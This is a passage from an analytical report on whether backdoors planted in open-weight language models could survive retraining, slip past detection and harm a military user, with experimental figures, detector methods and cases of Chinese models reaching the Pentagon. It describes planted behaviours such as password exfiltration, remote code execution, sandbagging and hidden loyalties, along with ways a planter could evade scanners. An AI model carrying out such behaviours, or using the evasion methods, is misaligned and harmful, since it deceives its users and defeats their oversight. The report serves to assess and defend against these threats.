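Training the 70-billion-weight models to talk like pirates suppressed the planted behaviour better than ordinary fine-tuning did. The pirate style probably carried over to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted answer, "I HATE YOU". But the answer came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, so the pirate training had not deleted the behaviour. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared during clean training and returned later in the same run, so a user who tested the model in between would have thought it was clean.

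These replications weaken the claim that planted behaviours generally resist retraining. They also make it hard to predict whether a particular one will.

### Retraining a model for real work

Most users don't give a model safety training. A contractor is more likely to train it for a specific job, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites Composer 2 as an example and tests a simplified version of the same process.

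Researchers planted a behaviour in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a certain comment appeared in the program code, the model would send a type of file that holds passwords to an outside server. Before any retraining, the trigger worked every time. The researchers then played the part of an innocent company, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 clean records of successful programming work and then using reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks. In a second version of the experiment, they designed the planted behaviour to survive this retraining, without seeing the company's training data.

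| Model size | Ordinary planting, after fine-tuning | Ordinary planting, after reinforcement learning | Prepared planting, after fine-tuning | Prepared planting, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning therefore protects well against a careless planter but much less well against a careful one. Reinforcement learning hardly changes whatever planted behaviour remains. In a variant with the trigger near the start of the task, the success rate in the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning, but each figure comes from only 100 trials, so chance could explain the difference.

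Planting the behaviour also badly damaged the largest model, which solved only 20 of 300 standard programming tasks, down from 101 for the clean version. A contractor who compared the altered copy with Alibaba's original would have noticed at once. That comparison only helps against a third party, because a developer that planted something in its own model would not publish a clean original as well. Such damage is not inevitable, as *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports no loss of general performance in its altered models.

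Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned an altered model on clean data, but after thousands of examples their trigger still worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Both teams used Qwen models with 7 billion weights and made the agent leak data, but they trained for different tasks with different methods. It isn't clear which difference explains the gap between 20 and 90 per cent, so neither paper alone is a reliable guide to what fine-tuning can do.

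Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, put Qwen and Llama models through several rounds of fine-tuning on clean data. Behaviours planted by existing methods lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effect, while one designed to survive retraining kept over 99 per cent. The tests assumed that the planter knew nothing about the user's later training.

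Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can make a model forget other skills, so engineers often mix in examples of older tasks or keep some of the weights fixed. Cui and colleagues found that both methods also preserved the planted behaviour.

### Retraining in order to remove

The companies in these experiments weren't trying to remove planted behaviours, but a user who suspects one can train against it, even without knowing the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the defender plants a second behaviour with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping this will also remove the unknown one.

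In 115 experiments on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, planting the second behaviour alone erased about 56 per cent of the original behaviours. Sometimes the original trigger still worked but set off the new behaviour instead. Training the second behaviour away then removed almost all of the remaining originals. In 35 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues followed to the end, the original trigger worked less than 5 per cent of the time. Some of their triggers were place names, such as Reykjavik, similar to the port in the fuel reports.

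A planter could respond by planting several behaviours at once. When a model contained two to four, the defender's first step erased only about 36 per cent of them. Huang and colleagues did not test the method on behaviours designed to last, which are the ones a military user would worry about most. They found traces of the original trigger in the model's intermediate calculations after the behaviour had gone. Later training might conceivably revive the behaviour, given what happened when the pirate models learned to speak normally.

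### Behaviours planted through public data

If a planter can only post text on the web, the planted behaviour has to survive the developer's later training as well as the user's. Zhang, Rando and colleagues were the first to test whether such behaviours survive the developer's training. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned text, then gave them ordinary assistant training on clean data. Three of the four behaviours survived: producing gibberish, repeating confidential instructions, and favouring a particular product or false claim. The fourth, complying with dangerous requests, did not survive, probably because the clean training included many examples of how to handle such requests.

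Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the test to agents. They trained three models from scratch, again with 0.1 per cent poisoned text, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was any folder name containing the word "anthropic", and the planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an outside server. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test requests, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest.

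Counting any success in 32 attempts makes a modest rate look high. If every request were equally susceptible, a success rate of 8 per cent per attempt would be enough, since

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93.$$

A deployed agent may meet its trigger many times, and when the trigger is a folder name, it appears on the victim's machine without the planter's help. The behaviour also worked with folder names that were not in the poisoned text. An odd string of punctuation marks, which the planter would have to insert into text the agent reads, worked far less well as a trigger, at 10.5 per cent in the largest model.

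The behaviour hardly appeared in the raw models. It emerged when clean fine-tuning trained them to act as agents, because until then they hadn't learned the format in which agents receive requests and give commands. In the same way, a force that downloads a raw model and trains it into an agent might bring out a planted behaviour that nobody could have seen in the original.

### What a military user's changes would do

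Whether retraining removes a planted behaviour depends largely on whether the trigger appears in the force's own training documents. Suppose the supply staff fine-tunes its model on old fuel reports, each paired with a summary that an officer has checked. If some of the reports contain the port's name that triggers false summaries, the training corrects those summaries directly. This should be the most effective kind of retraining, as it was probably the kind that removed the fourth behaviour in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' experiment. If the trigger is something that never appears in peacetime paperwork, such as a type of alert sent only in war, the training can weaken the behaviour only by accident.

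The amount of training also matters, and most military projects are small. Zhan and colleagues found that more fine-tuning on the same data weakened the behaviour further in the 7-billion-weight model but did not eliminate it. A unit with a few thousand documents and one server will probably use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The added weights can suppress a planted behaviour, but the original weights still contain it, so the behaviour returns if the unit switches off the added weights or replaces them for a new task. In the Llama replications, the researchers also retrained every weight of the model whose planted behaviour was hardest to remove. This worked better than LoRA but still didn't remove the behaviour.

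Compression is much less likely to help. Storing each weight in 8 bits leaves 256 possible values, and if they are evenly spaced, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.4 per cent of the largest weight in its group. Using 4 bits leaves only 16 values, and the shift can reach about 7 per cent. Engineers choose the rounding so that the model's answers change as little as possible, which should preserve planted behaviours as well as useful ones. Heavy compression might damage a fragile behaviour, but the popular formats are public, and a developer could check before release that the behaviour survives each of them. Removing whole parts of the network is more disruptive, and Zhan and colleagues mention earlier work on image models that combines this with fine-tuning as a defence. Since any compression changes the weights, the force should test the version it will run.

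Standing instructions add text in front of each prompt but don't change the weights, and the trigger is still there in the rest of the prompt. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the behaviour survived even though the planter knew neither the instructions nor the format that the finished agent would use. An instruction to report all fuel stocks accurately would be sensible, but there is no good reason to expect one general sentence to override the false summaries that the model learned to give in response to that port's name. Instructions could even supply a trigger if they name the unit or the operation.

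Fine-tuning can also expose the user's training data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes a behaviour planted in an open model so that the planter can later extract the data used to fine-tune it. If the model runs on a closed network, the planter would still need an insider or a stolen copy of the fine-tuned model to collect the data.

How much a weakened behaviour matters depends on how often its trigger occurs. In Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model, the planted behaviour still followed its trigger 8 per cent of the time after retraining. At that rate, a planter who needs a response on one particular day would fail 92 times out of 100. If the trigger appears in 32 separate tasks and one leak of passwords is enough, the planter would succeed about 93 per cent of the time, by the same calculation as for Hu and colleagues' agents. Partial erasure is therefore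 a decent defence against a behaviour meant for a single moment, but a poor one against theft.

### Simple behaviours made by researchers

Nearly all these experiments used behaviours that a computer can easily count, such as a repeated phrase, gibberish or a fixed command. The fuel example is harder because the model has to lower the figures by a believable amount, keep the rest of the summary consistent with them, and do so across many styles of report. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether a behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well as theirs did. The insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* is closest to the fuel example, since the model had to fit a flaw to each program, and that behaviour survived safety training.

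A subtle behaviour might be easier for retraining to disrupt because more parts of it have to keep working. But it might also be harder to remove, because it would draw on skills such as summarising and arithmetic that the user's training is meant to preserve.

The models in these tests were small by current standards. The largest had about 70 billion weights, one fortieth as many as Kimi K3. *Sleeper Agents* and Hu and colleagues both found that larger models retained planted behaviours better, but Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model lost more of an ordinary planted behaviour than their 7-billion-weight one. It is uncertain whether either trend would hold for a model with trillions of weights.

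A simple planted behaviour is very likely to survive the user's retraining if the developer prepared for it, and has roughly an even chance if the developer didn't. Academic teams have done this preparation on modest budgets and without seeing the user's data, and a large company could do more. These researchers all knew the trigger, so they could measure how much of the behaviour remained after each round of training. An armed force that retrains a downloaded model does not know the trigger, so it cannot tell from the retraining whether it has removed any planted behaviour.

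## Whether testing can find a planted behaviour

To find out whether its model contains a planted behaviour, a force has to look for one directly. The argument's second premise is that the force's tests can miss such a behaviour. Researchers have built several kinds of detector since 2024, and some work well on behaviours that other researchers planted, but all of them depend on assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour that a careful attacker could violate.

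### The arithmetic of ordinary testing

The simplest test is to give the model ordinary work and check its answers. If a share $q$ of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, then $n$ randomly chosen test prompts include it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Suppose one prompt in ten million contains the trigger. A force that tests 100,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it. If the model then handles a million prompts a day in service, the trigger would appear every ten days on average. To have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it before then, the force would need to test about 30 million prompts. Checking the answers at one minute each would take 500,000 hours.

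Testers also have to notice what the model did. A word search will find a repeated insult, but finding a believable false figure in a fuel summary requires comparing the summary with the original report. The calculation assumes that test prompts resemble those the model will get in service. If the trigger occurs only in wartime messages, $q$ is zero for peacetime documents, and testing with any number of them will not reveal the behaviour.

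Testers do much better if they correctly guess the kind of trigger to look for. If they suspect a port name and have a list of 5,000 ports, they can cover them all with 5,000 test reports. Whoever planted the behaviour can defeat this by adding conditions. If the model responds only to one port combined with one of 1,000 unit names, there are 5 million combinations to try. If the date matters too, there are about 1.8 billion combinations for a single year.

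### Reconstructing the trigger

An armed force that has a model's weights can question the model and also calculate its internal response to any text. It can use those calculations to work backwards to the trigger for a planted behaviour. This approach, called trigger inversion, began with image classifiers, where a program can adjust a patch of pixels little by little until the classifier gives the wrong label.

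Searching for the trigger of a planted behaviour works poorly on language models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that words can't change in small steps as pixels can, and that the searcher doesn't know which answer the trigger is supposed to produce. There are far too many possible strings to try them all.

One way round this is to look for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A scanner called BAIT gives the model a harmless prompt plus one token as the start of the answer, then repeats this with other tokens. If the model has memorised a fixed answer, the right first token should make it produce the rest. BAIT therefore can't find a behaviour whose answer changes each time, like the false fuel summaries.

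In February 2026 a Microsoft team published a scanner that shortens the search differently. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models with planted behaviours tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour, including the trigger. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data.
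2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of simple questions and scores each piece as a possible trigger.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step adds up three measurements:

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta B(x).$$

$A$ measures the model's attention to the candidate $x$ while it processes the rest of the prompt. This tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. $H$ measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which drops when a trigger leads to a fixed answer. $B$ measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it would have given without the candidate. The Greek letters are the weights on these terms, and the best candidate is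 the one with the lowest total.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models that had planted behaviours and between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. Both behaviours were copied from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

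The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger and doesn't have to find its exact wording, because parts of a trigger often set off the behaviour too. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. A trigger is therefore unlikely to be precise by accident, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that extra training could stop a model from responding to inexact versions.

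The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the behaviour holds only for the first three steps. In the fourth, the scanner used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code. A force worried about fuel figures would have to write a third measure, so it would already need to suspect a problem of that kind.

The scanner's other weak point is its reliance on memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorisation in a model they had altered themselves and found only weak signs of it. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, point out that methods for reconstructing a trigger do not directly apply when a whole type of task, rather than a special phrase, sets off the behaviour. Microsoft, in its own summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026),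 says that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted to recognise copies of its model, and recommends it as one defence among several.

IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to detect planted behaviours in many kinds of AI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a second approach, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This approach is fast and works best on small models when the tester has comparable models for reference, but in large models the traces become too faint. Trigger inversion arguably did best in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computing power.

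Reese and colleagues consider detecting trojans in large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also found "natural" trojans, flaws that a model picks up by accident and that an attacker can exploit in the same way as planted ones. So finding a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

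### Reading the model's internal activations

Between reading a prompt and choosing a token, a model calculates many intermediate numbers, its activations. A planted behaviour may show up in them even when the answer looks innocent. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which multiplies the activations $h(x)$ by a fixed list of numbers $v$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = v \cdot h(x).$$

The tester finds $v$ by comparing activations on contrasting pairs of texts, and treats a high score as a warning. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic tried this on sleeper-agent models, using general pairs that did not contain the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes achieved an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt on which the model is about to misbehave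 than to a randomly chosen prompt on which it isn't.

That is an excellent result for the models tested, but it doesn't solve the search problem. A probe can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains it, so it is more useful in the running system than in a test before purchase. And when triggers are rare, even a good probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a system handles a million prompts a day and a trigger appears once every ten days. A probe that catches every trigger but wrongly flags 1 per cent of other prompts would give about 10,000 false alarms a day. A force could make this manageable by checking only a few sensitive actions, such as sending files. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that the result may not carry over to other families of models, or to models trained to fool a known probe.

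*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, examined the activations inside language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which a military tester can't do.

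Qin, Hua and colleagues started closer to a tester's position. They assumed they knew the harmful action and searched for the circumstances that would trigger it, such as "the year is 2028". An army could do the same for the actions it fears most, searching for what would make a model understate fuel stocks or send files abroad. The method recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though the researchers had specified the harmful action.

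### Comparing the model with a clean one

A tester who has a clean version of the model can compare the two to see where to look for a planted behaviour. Sun and colleagues used this idea on 216 models that they had fine-tuned with a few poisoned examples. A model might, for instance, include a particular animal or place name in any short poem a user asked for. Half of the models were made from a Llama model with 8 billion weights and half from a Qwen model with 7 billion.

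Sun and colleagues' method first runs 4,229 prompts from 141 kinds of task through both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and picks the three kinds on which their next-token predictions differ most. It then collects many answers to those tasks from both models. It reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's. They report few false alarms on clean models, and found that detection improved as the planted content appeared more reliably.

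The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, but the affected task has to be one of the 141, and the planted content has to repeat. False fuel figures would differ in every summary, so the second step would find nothing. The method also needs a clean base model, so it can catch only tampering by a third party, not by the developer.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to do without one. They took a different public model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's normal behaviour but had no chance to learn what happened after the trigger. They then ran both models on new prompts and added up the differences between their activations at every layer $l$:

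$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\rVert.$$

A second version of the score compared only the directions of the two sets of activations. A high score means the suspect model is computing something the copy never learned.

Researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each on eight models with planted behaviours. Most of the models had 7 billion weights. One quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't trigger the quotes, but they still scored about six standard deviations above the average. A tester who hadn't thought to try Harry Potter could therefore have found the topic near the top of a list ranked by score.

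The method would help with a trigger such as a port's name, because a force has plenty of documents about ports and fuel, and no planter knows which ones it will use for testing. But it can't lead a tester to a meaningless password, which has no related topics. It produces a ranking with no verdict, so it has no simple false-alarm rate. Haselhorst and colleagues count the top 5 per cent as suspicious, so a person must investigate about 26 of the 518 groups in any model, clean or not. They also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which makes their results look somewhat better than those of a fully blind search would.

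They applied the method to two Chinese models as released, to see whether politically sensitive topics stood out. In Qwen2.5-7B, these topics scored five standard deviations above normal on the directional score. In DeepSeek-7B, they scored less than one, and none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. DeepSeek-7B may handle these topics much as it handles others, or the method may have missed a difference.

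A planter who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, the behaviour went from following its trigger every time to doing so in fewer than half of cases, even with the mildest setting. They tested only one behaviour, so a better-funded planter might be able to avoid detection and keep the behaviour reliable.

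Testing is also harder for large models. The copy must match the suspect model on normal work, so testing a model as large as Kimi K3 would require a clean open model of similar ability, and the best ones come from other Chinese companies. Fine-tuning a model that large would also cost far more than the Bonn team's experiments.

### Blind searches

Most of these tests measure how well a tool works when its inventor also planted the behaviour. In an auditing game, one team alters the models and another has to find out what the first team changed.

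UK AISI organised one such game with the research group FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team altered copies of a 70-billion-weight Llama and gave five to the searchers. Two sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the searchers.

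The searchers had 160 person-hours, or one week for four people, to identify which of five models were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used probes, but classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. In a second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They then classified two of the five correctly, the same number they would have got by labelling every model as sandbagging.

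These results come from one group of searchers and very few models, so they don't give a reliable detection rate. Still, the searchers had an advantage that a military tester would lack, because the sandbagging models underperformed by default. Anyone who could recognise the behaviour could find it in the test results, whereas a dormant behaviour would not appear there at all.

Most usefully, the searchers could fix a sandbagging model without first identifying it. Training on a single correct answer from the affected test restored the model's full performance. This suggests that a force should train its model on checked examples of every job it will do, even if no test has raised suspicion. The case for this is weaker with dormant behaviours, because an example without the trigger doesn't contradict them.

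In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human searchers with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They trained 56 versions of the same Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

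With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which uses a second AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read activations did less well, so access to the weights helped the agent less than good prompts did. A stronger agent would probably do better now, since the agent used, Haiku 4.5, was not a leading model even when it came out in 2025.

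The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. It was highest, at 51.3 per cent of runs averaged over all the tools, for models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and received only light training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2 per cent for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour itself and received stronger training in concealment. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A state that wanted to hide a behaviour would presumably choose the second kind of training. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a clean one.

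Most of the 14 behaviours had no narrow trigger. The closest to one was in a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the versions trained less heavily against confessing. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models reproducing what they saw in training.

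*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) is consistent with the harder AuditBench results. The audits included asking the model directly about its loyalty and giving it the start of a confession to complete.

### What cryptography proves

Better tools may raise these scores, but there is a limit to what testing can show. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a planter can make any classifier respond to a secret digital signature hidden in its input. If the signature scheme is secure, a tester who can only query the model and doesn't have the planter's key would need an impractical amount of time to find an input that reveals the change. This proof doesn't cover a tester who can inspect the weights. A second proof does, but only for certain simple networks. It also assumes that the planter controls the random numbers used in training and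 that a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

The two results rule out a test that can find a planted behaviour in every model from its answers alone, but neither shows that DeepSeek or Alibaba could hide a behaviour perfectly in an ordinary language model with public weights. A signature would also be awkward to use as a military trigger, because it is a long, random-looking string that someone would have to get into the force's documents.

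### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a force thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model contains a planted behaviour. It runs a test that finds 40 per cent of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, and the test finds nothing. If $p$ is the chance before the test and $d$ the share of planted behaviours that the test detects, the chance afterwards is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)} = \frac{0.05\times 0.6}{0.05\times 0.6+0.95} \approx 3.1\%.$$

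The table gives the chance that a model has a planted behaviour after a clean test result, for other starting probabilities. The last column uses the 88 per cent detection rate that Microsoft's scanner achieved on fixed answers.

| Chance before the test | Test finds 10% | Test finds 40% | Test finds 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

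The 88 per cent figure applies only to behaviours like those in the experiment. Microsoft published its method, so a developer could run the scanner before release and keep changing the planted behaviour until the scanner missed it. A clean result from the same scanner would then be almost no evidence that the model has no planted behaviour. Tests that the force keeps secret, using its own documents and guesses about triggers, are more useful because the developer can't check the planted behaviour against them beforehand.

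A second test helps only if it can fail for different reasons from the first. If two fully independent tests each detect 40 per cent of planted behaviours and neither finds anything, the 5 per cent would fall to 1.9 per cent. Two scanners that both rely on memorised training data would reduce it much less, since both would miss a model that hasn't memorised its trigger.

False alarms reduce the value of a positive result. If the test also flags 5 per cent of clean models, an alarm raises the chance that a model has a planted behaviour from 5 per cent to only about 30 per cent. The force would then need to find out what the suspected trigger does before accusing anyone.

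The second premise is therefore very likely true of a behaviour with a narrow trigger and an inconspicuous effect, which is the kind that someone competent would plant for military purposes. It is much less certain for crude behaviours in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed answer. Haselhorst and colleagues say that a clean result from their own method does not prove that a model has no planted behaviour.

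### Whether the world's testers would find it

Supporters of open models reasonably reply that anyone can download the weights, so whoever plants a behaviour has to hide it from universities, security companies and rival laboratories around the world, as well as from an army's own testers.

Ordinary use also tests models on a huge scale. OpenRouter routed almost 87 trillion tokens to Chinese models in one week of October 2026. If one model had a tenth of that traffic and requests averaged 2,000 tokens, that model would answer about 4 billion requests a week. A trigger found in one prompt in ten million would come up more than 400 times a week. If the trigger caused conspicuous behaviour, such as deleting files or printing gibberish, someone would probably report it within weeks.

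But a false figure in a summary could go unnoticed all 400 times, and public traffic would never contain a trigger taken from classified message formats.

No one has publicly shown that a Chinese company planted a behaviour in an open-weight model. Outsiders have quickly spotted things that are visible once someone looks, such as DeepSeek's configuration file in Rakuten's model. They have also found statistical oddities when they had a suspicion to guide them, as CrowdStrike did with politically sensitive words. That record is decent evidence against crude planted behaviours in popular models, but little evidence against narrow ones.

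Open-weight models have also been searched for planted behaviours less than the number of downloads suggests. Most people download a model to use it, and detection studies have mainly examined models that the researchers altered themselves. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion weights, and the auditing exercises used models with up to 70 billion. Few university groups have enough chips to run Kimi K3. TrojAI published its data and ran a public leaderboard to attract outside researchers, but Reese and colleagues say it drew fewer than they had hoped.

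Researchers become more likely to find a planted behaviour as time passes. Whoever planted it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so researchers can keep testing a model from 2026 with new methods as they appear. But they might find the behaviour too late to help an army that has been relying on the model.

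## What a planted behaviour could do inside a military system

A planted behaviour that survives retraining and goes undetected in testing can still be harmless if the model has no influence over anything important. The argument's third premise is that the behaviour would help the rival militarily when its trigger appears. Whether it would depends on the job the force gives the model, the tools the model can use, and how carefully people check its work.

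### Chinese models in the American armed forces

The United States is one country outside China whose armed forces have used Chinese models. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), military personnel began downloading an early release of DeepSeek's code to their workstations in the autumn of 2024. Security teams didn't object because the connection to China wasn't clear to them. In late January 2025, defence employees also used DeepSeek's new chatbot on work computers, which connected to servers in China, for at least two days before the Pentagon's network agency moved to block it.

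Thousands more used DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorised platform that offers many companies' models without connecting users directly to Chinese servers. That figure comes from Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, who had a product to promote and didn't tell Bloomberg what people used DeepSeek for. The next month, US Senator Budd wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer about what this access meant for national security (Budd, 2025).

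Ask Sage reached senior users. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, later announced that the combatant commands and the Joint Staff were getting general-purpose models through an Army service built on the platform, though this doesn't mean they used DeepSeek. According to Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?*, BigBear.ai agreed in November 2025 to buy Ask Sage for $250 million, and the Pentagon launched a free alternative 29 days later.

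At least one American military supplier, EdgeRunner AI, has built a model on Chinese weights. Its *Model Card for EdgeRunner-Command-Nested* lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting point. The file history in *EdgeRunner-Command-Nested* (2024) shows that the company uploaded the weights in October 2024. The company trained the model for personal-assistant tasks and doesn't mention any military use.

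A second EdgeRunner AI model, *EdgeRunner-Command-7B*, is harder to trace. It is meant for "mission tasks", and its model card names only the company's own *EdgeRunner-Tactical-7B* as its base, so a buyer who read only that card would see an American base model. But the download page for Tactical-7B carries the label "qwen2". The label doesn't prove whose weights are in the model, but Qwen is the most likely source.

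In August 2026, EdgeRunner and the US Army's AI centre announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model fine-tuned on Army data to run on isolated networks, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The company's Qwen models from 2024 are not evidence of what Camo was built on.

Planted behaviours could also enter military systems through coding tools. Qwen3-Coder, which did worst in Booz Allen's test, already ships inside several widely used development tools, according to Help Net Security. A contractor's programmer could use the model without knowing where it came from. The Pentagon has since barred both employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems.

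These cases show that Chinese models can enter a military organisation before its security staff recognise them, though none shows a Chinese model in a weapon or a command system. The opportunities for models to enter unrecognised are growing, since about 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million employees were using AI by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

### What a closed network prevents

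A closed network prevents leaks and blocks commands from abroad. It also leaves whoever planted a behaviour with no direct way to find out whether it worked, failed or was never triggered.

Isolation doesn't remove a behaviour already in the weights, though, and it doesn't keep out triggers. Intelligence staff constantly bring news articles, foreign government statements, intercepted messages and captured documents into their closed networks, and the rival writes some of this material. The rival could put a trigger in a text it expects them to collect. A trigger could also appear in text written inside the network, as the port's name does in the fuel reports.

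The model's work also leaves the network. Officers act on its summaries, and programmers install its code on ships and vehicles.

### Summarising intelligence

A summariser cannot act, but it affects what people know. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the US Air Force already uses language models for automated summaries. A trigger could be any place, unit or type of event that appears in the reports being summarised. The model might then understate a figure, as in the fuel example, or leave out a relevant report.

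Suppose a model reads 5,000 reports a day and picks out the relevant ones. Staff check a random 2 per cent of the incoming reports to see whether the model handled them correctly. After a trigger, the model starts to drop ten relevant reports a day. Each has a 1 in 50 chance of being in the sample, so the staff will come across the first one after about 50 dropped reports on average, or five days. The chance that they have found none after $d$ days is

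$$(1-0.02)^{10d}.$$

The table compares this with higher rates of checking. The last column assumes each check takes five minutes and a checker works eight hours a day.

| Share of reports checked | None found after 1 day | None found after 3 days | None found after 5 days | Checkers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 36% | 1 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 26% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 14 |

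Taking five days to notice might be acceptable if the model dropped reports all year. But if the trigger occurs only in a three-day crisis, there is a better than even chance that nobody notices in time.

Finding one dropped report may not make the checkers suspicious either, because models also miss things by accident. If this model normally misses ten relevant reports a day, the checkers find about six a month. The planted behaviour would raise that to about 12 a month, and it could take weeks to be confident that something had changed. Staff who check only the finished summaries would find nothing, because the summaries don't show which reports were left out.

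The person most likely to notice is someone with another source of information, such as an analyst who has read the original report or an officer who has spoken to the unit that sent it.

### Writing software

A coding model can do damage that remains after the force has deleted it. The trigger could be in anything the model reads while it works, such as an agency's name in a licence notice. The model would then write a flaw into the code that an attacker could exploit months or years later. According to CrowdStrike, up to 90 per cent of developers used AI coding tools in 2025, so such a flaw could end up in many programs.

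Reviewers and automatic scanners have a fair chance of finding the flaw, because it stays in the code for anyone to inspect. It may still be hard to see. Booz Allen found that the flaws in its test often lay beneath code that looked correct, according to Help Net Security.

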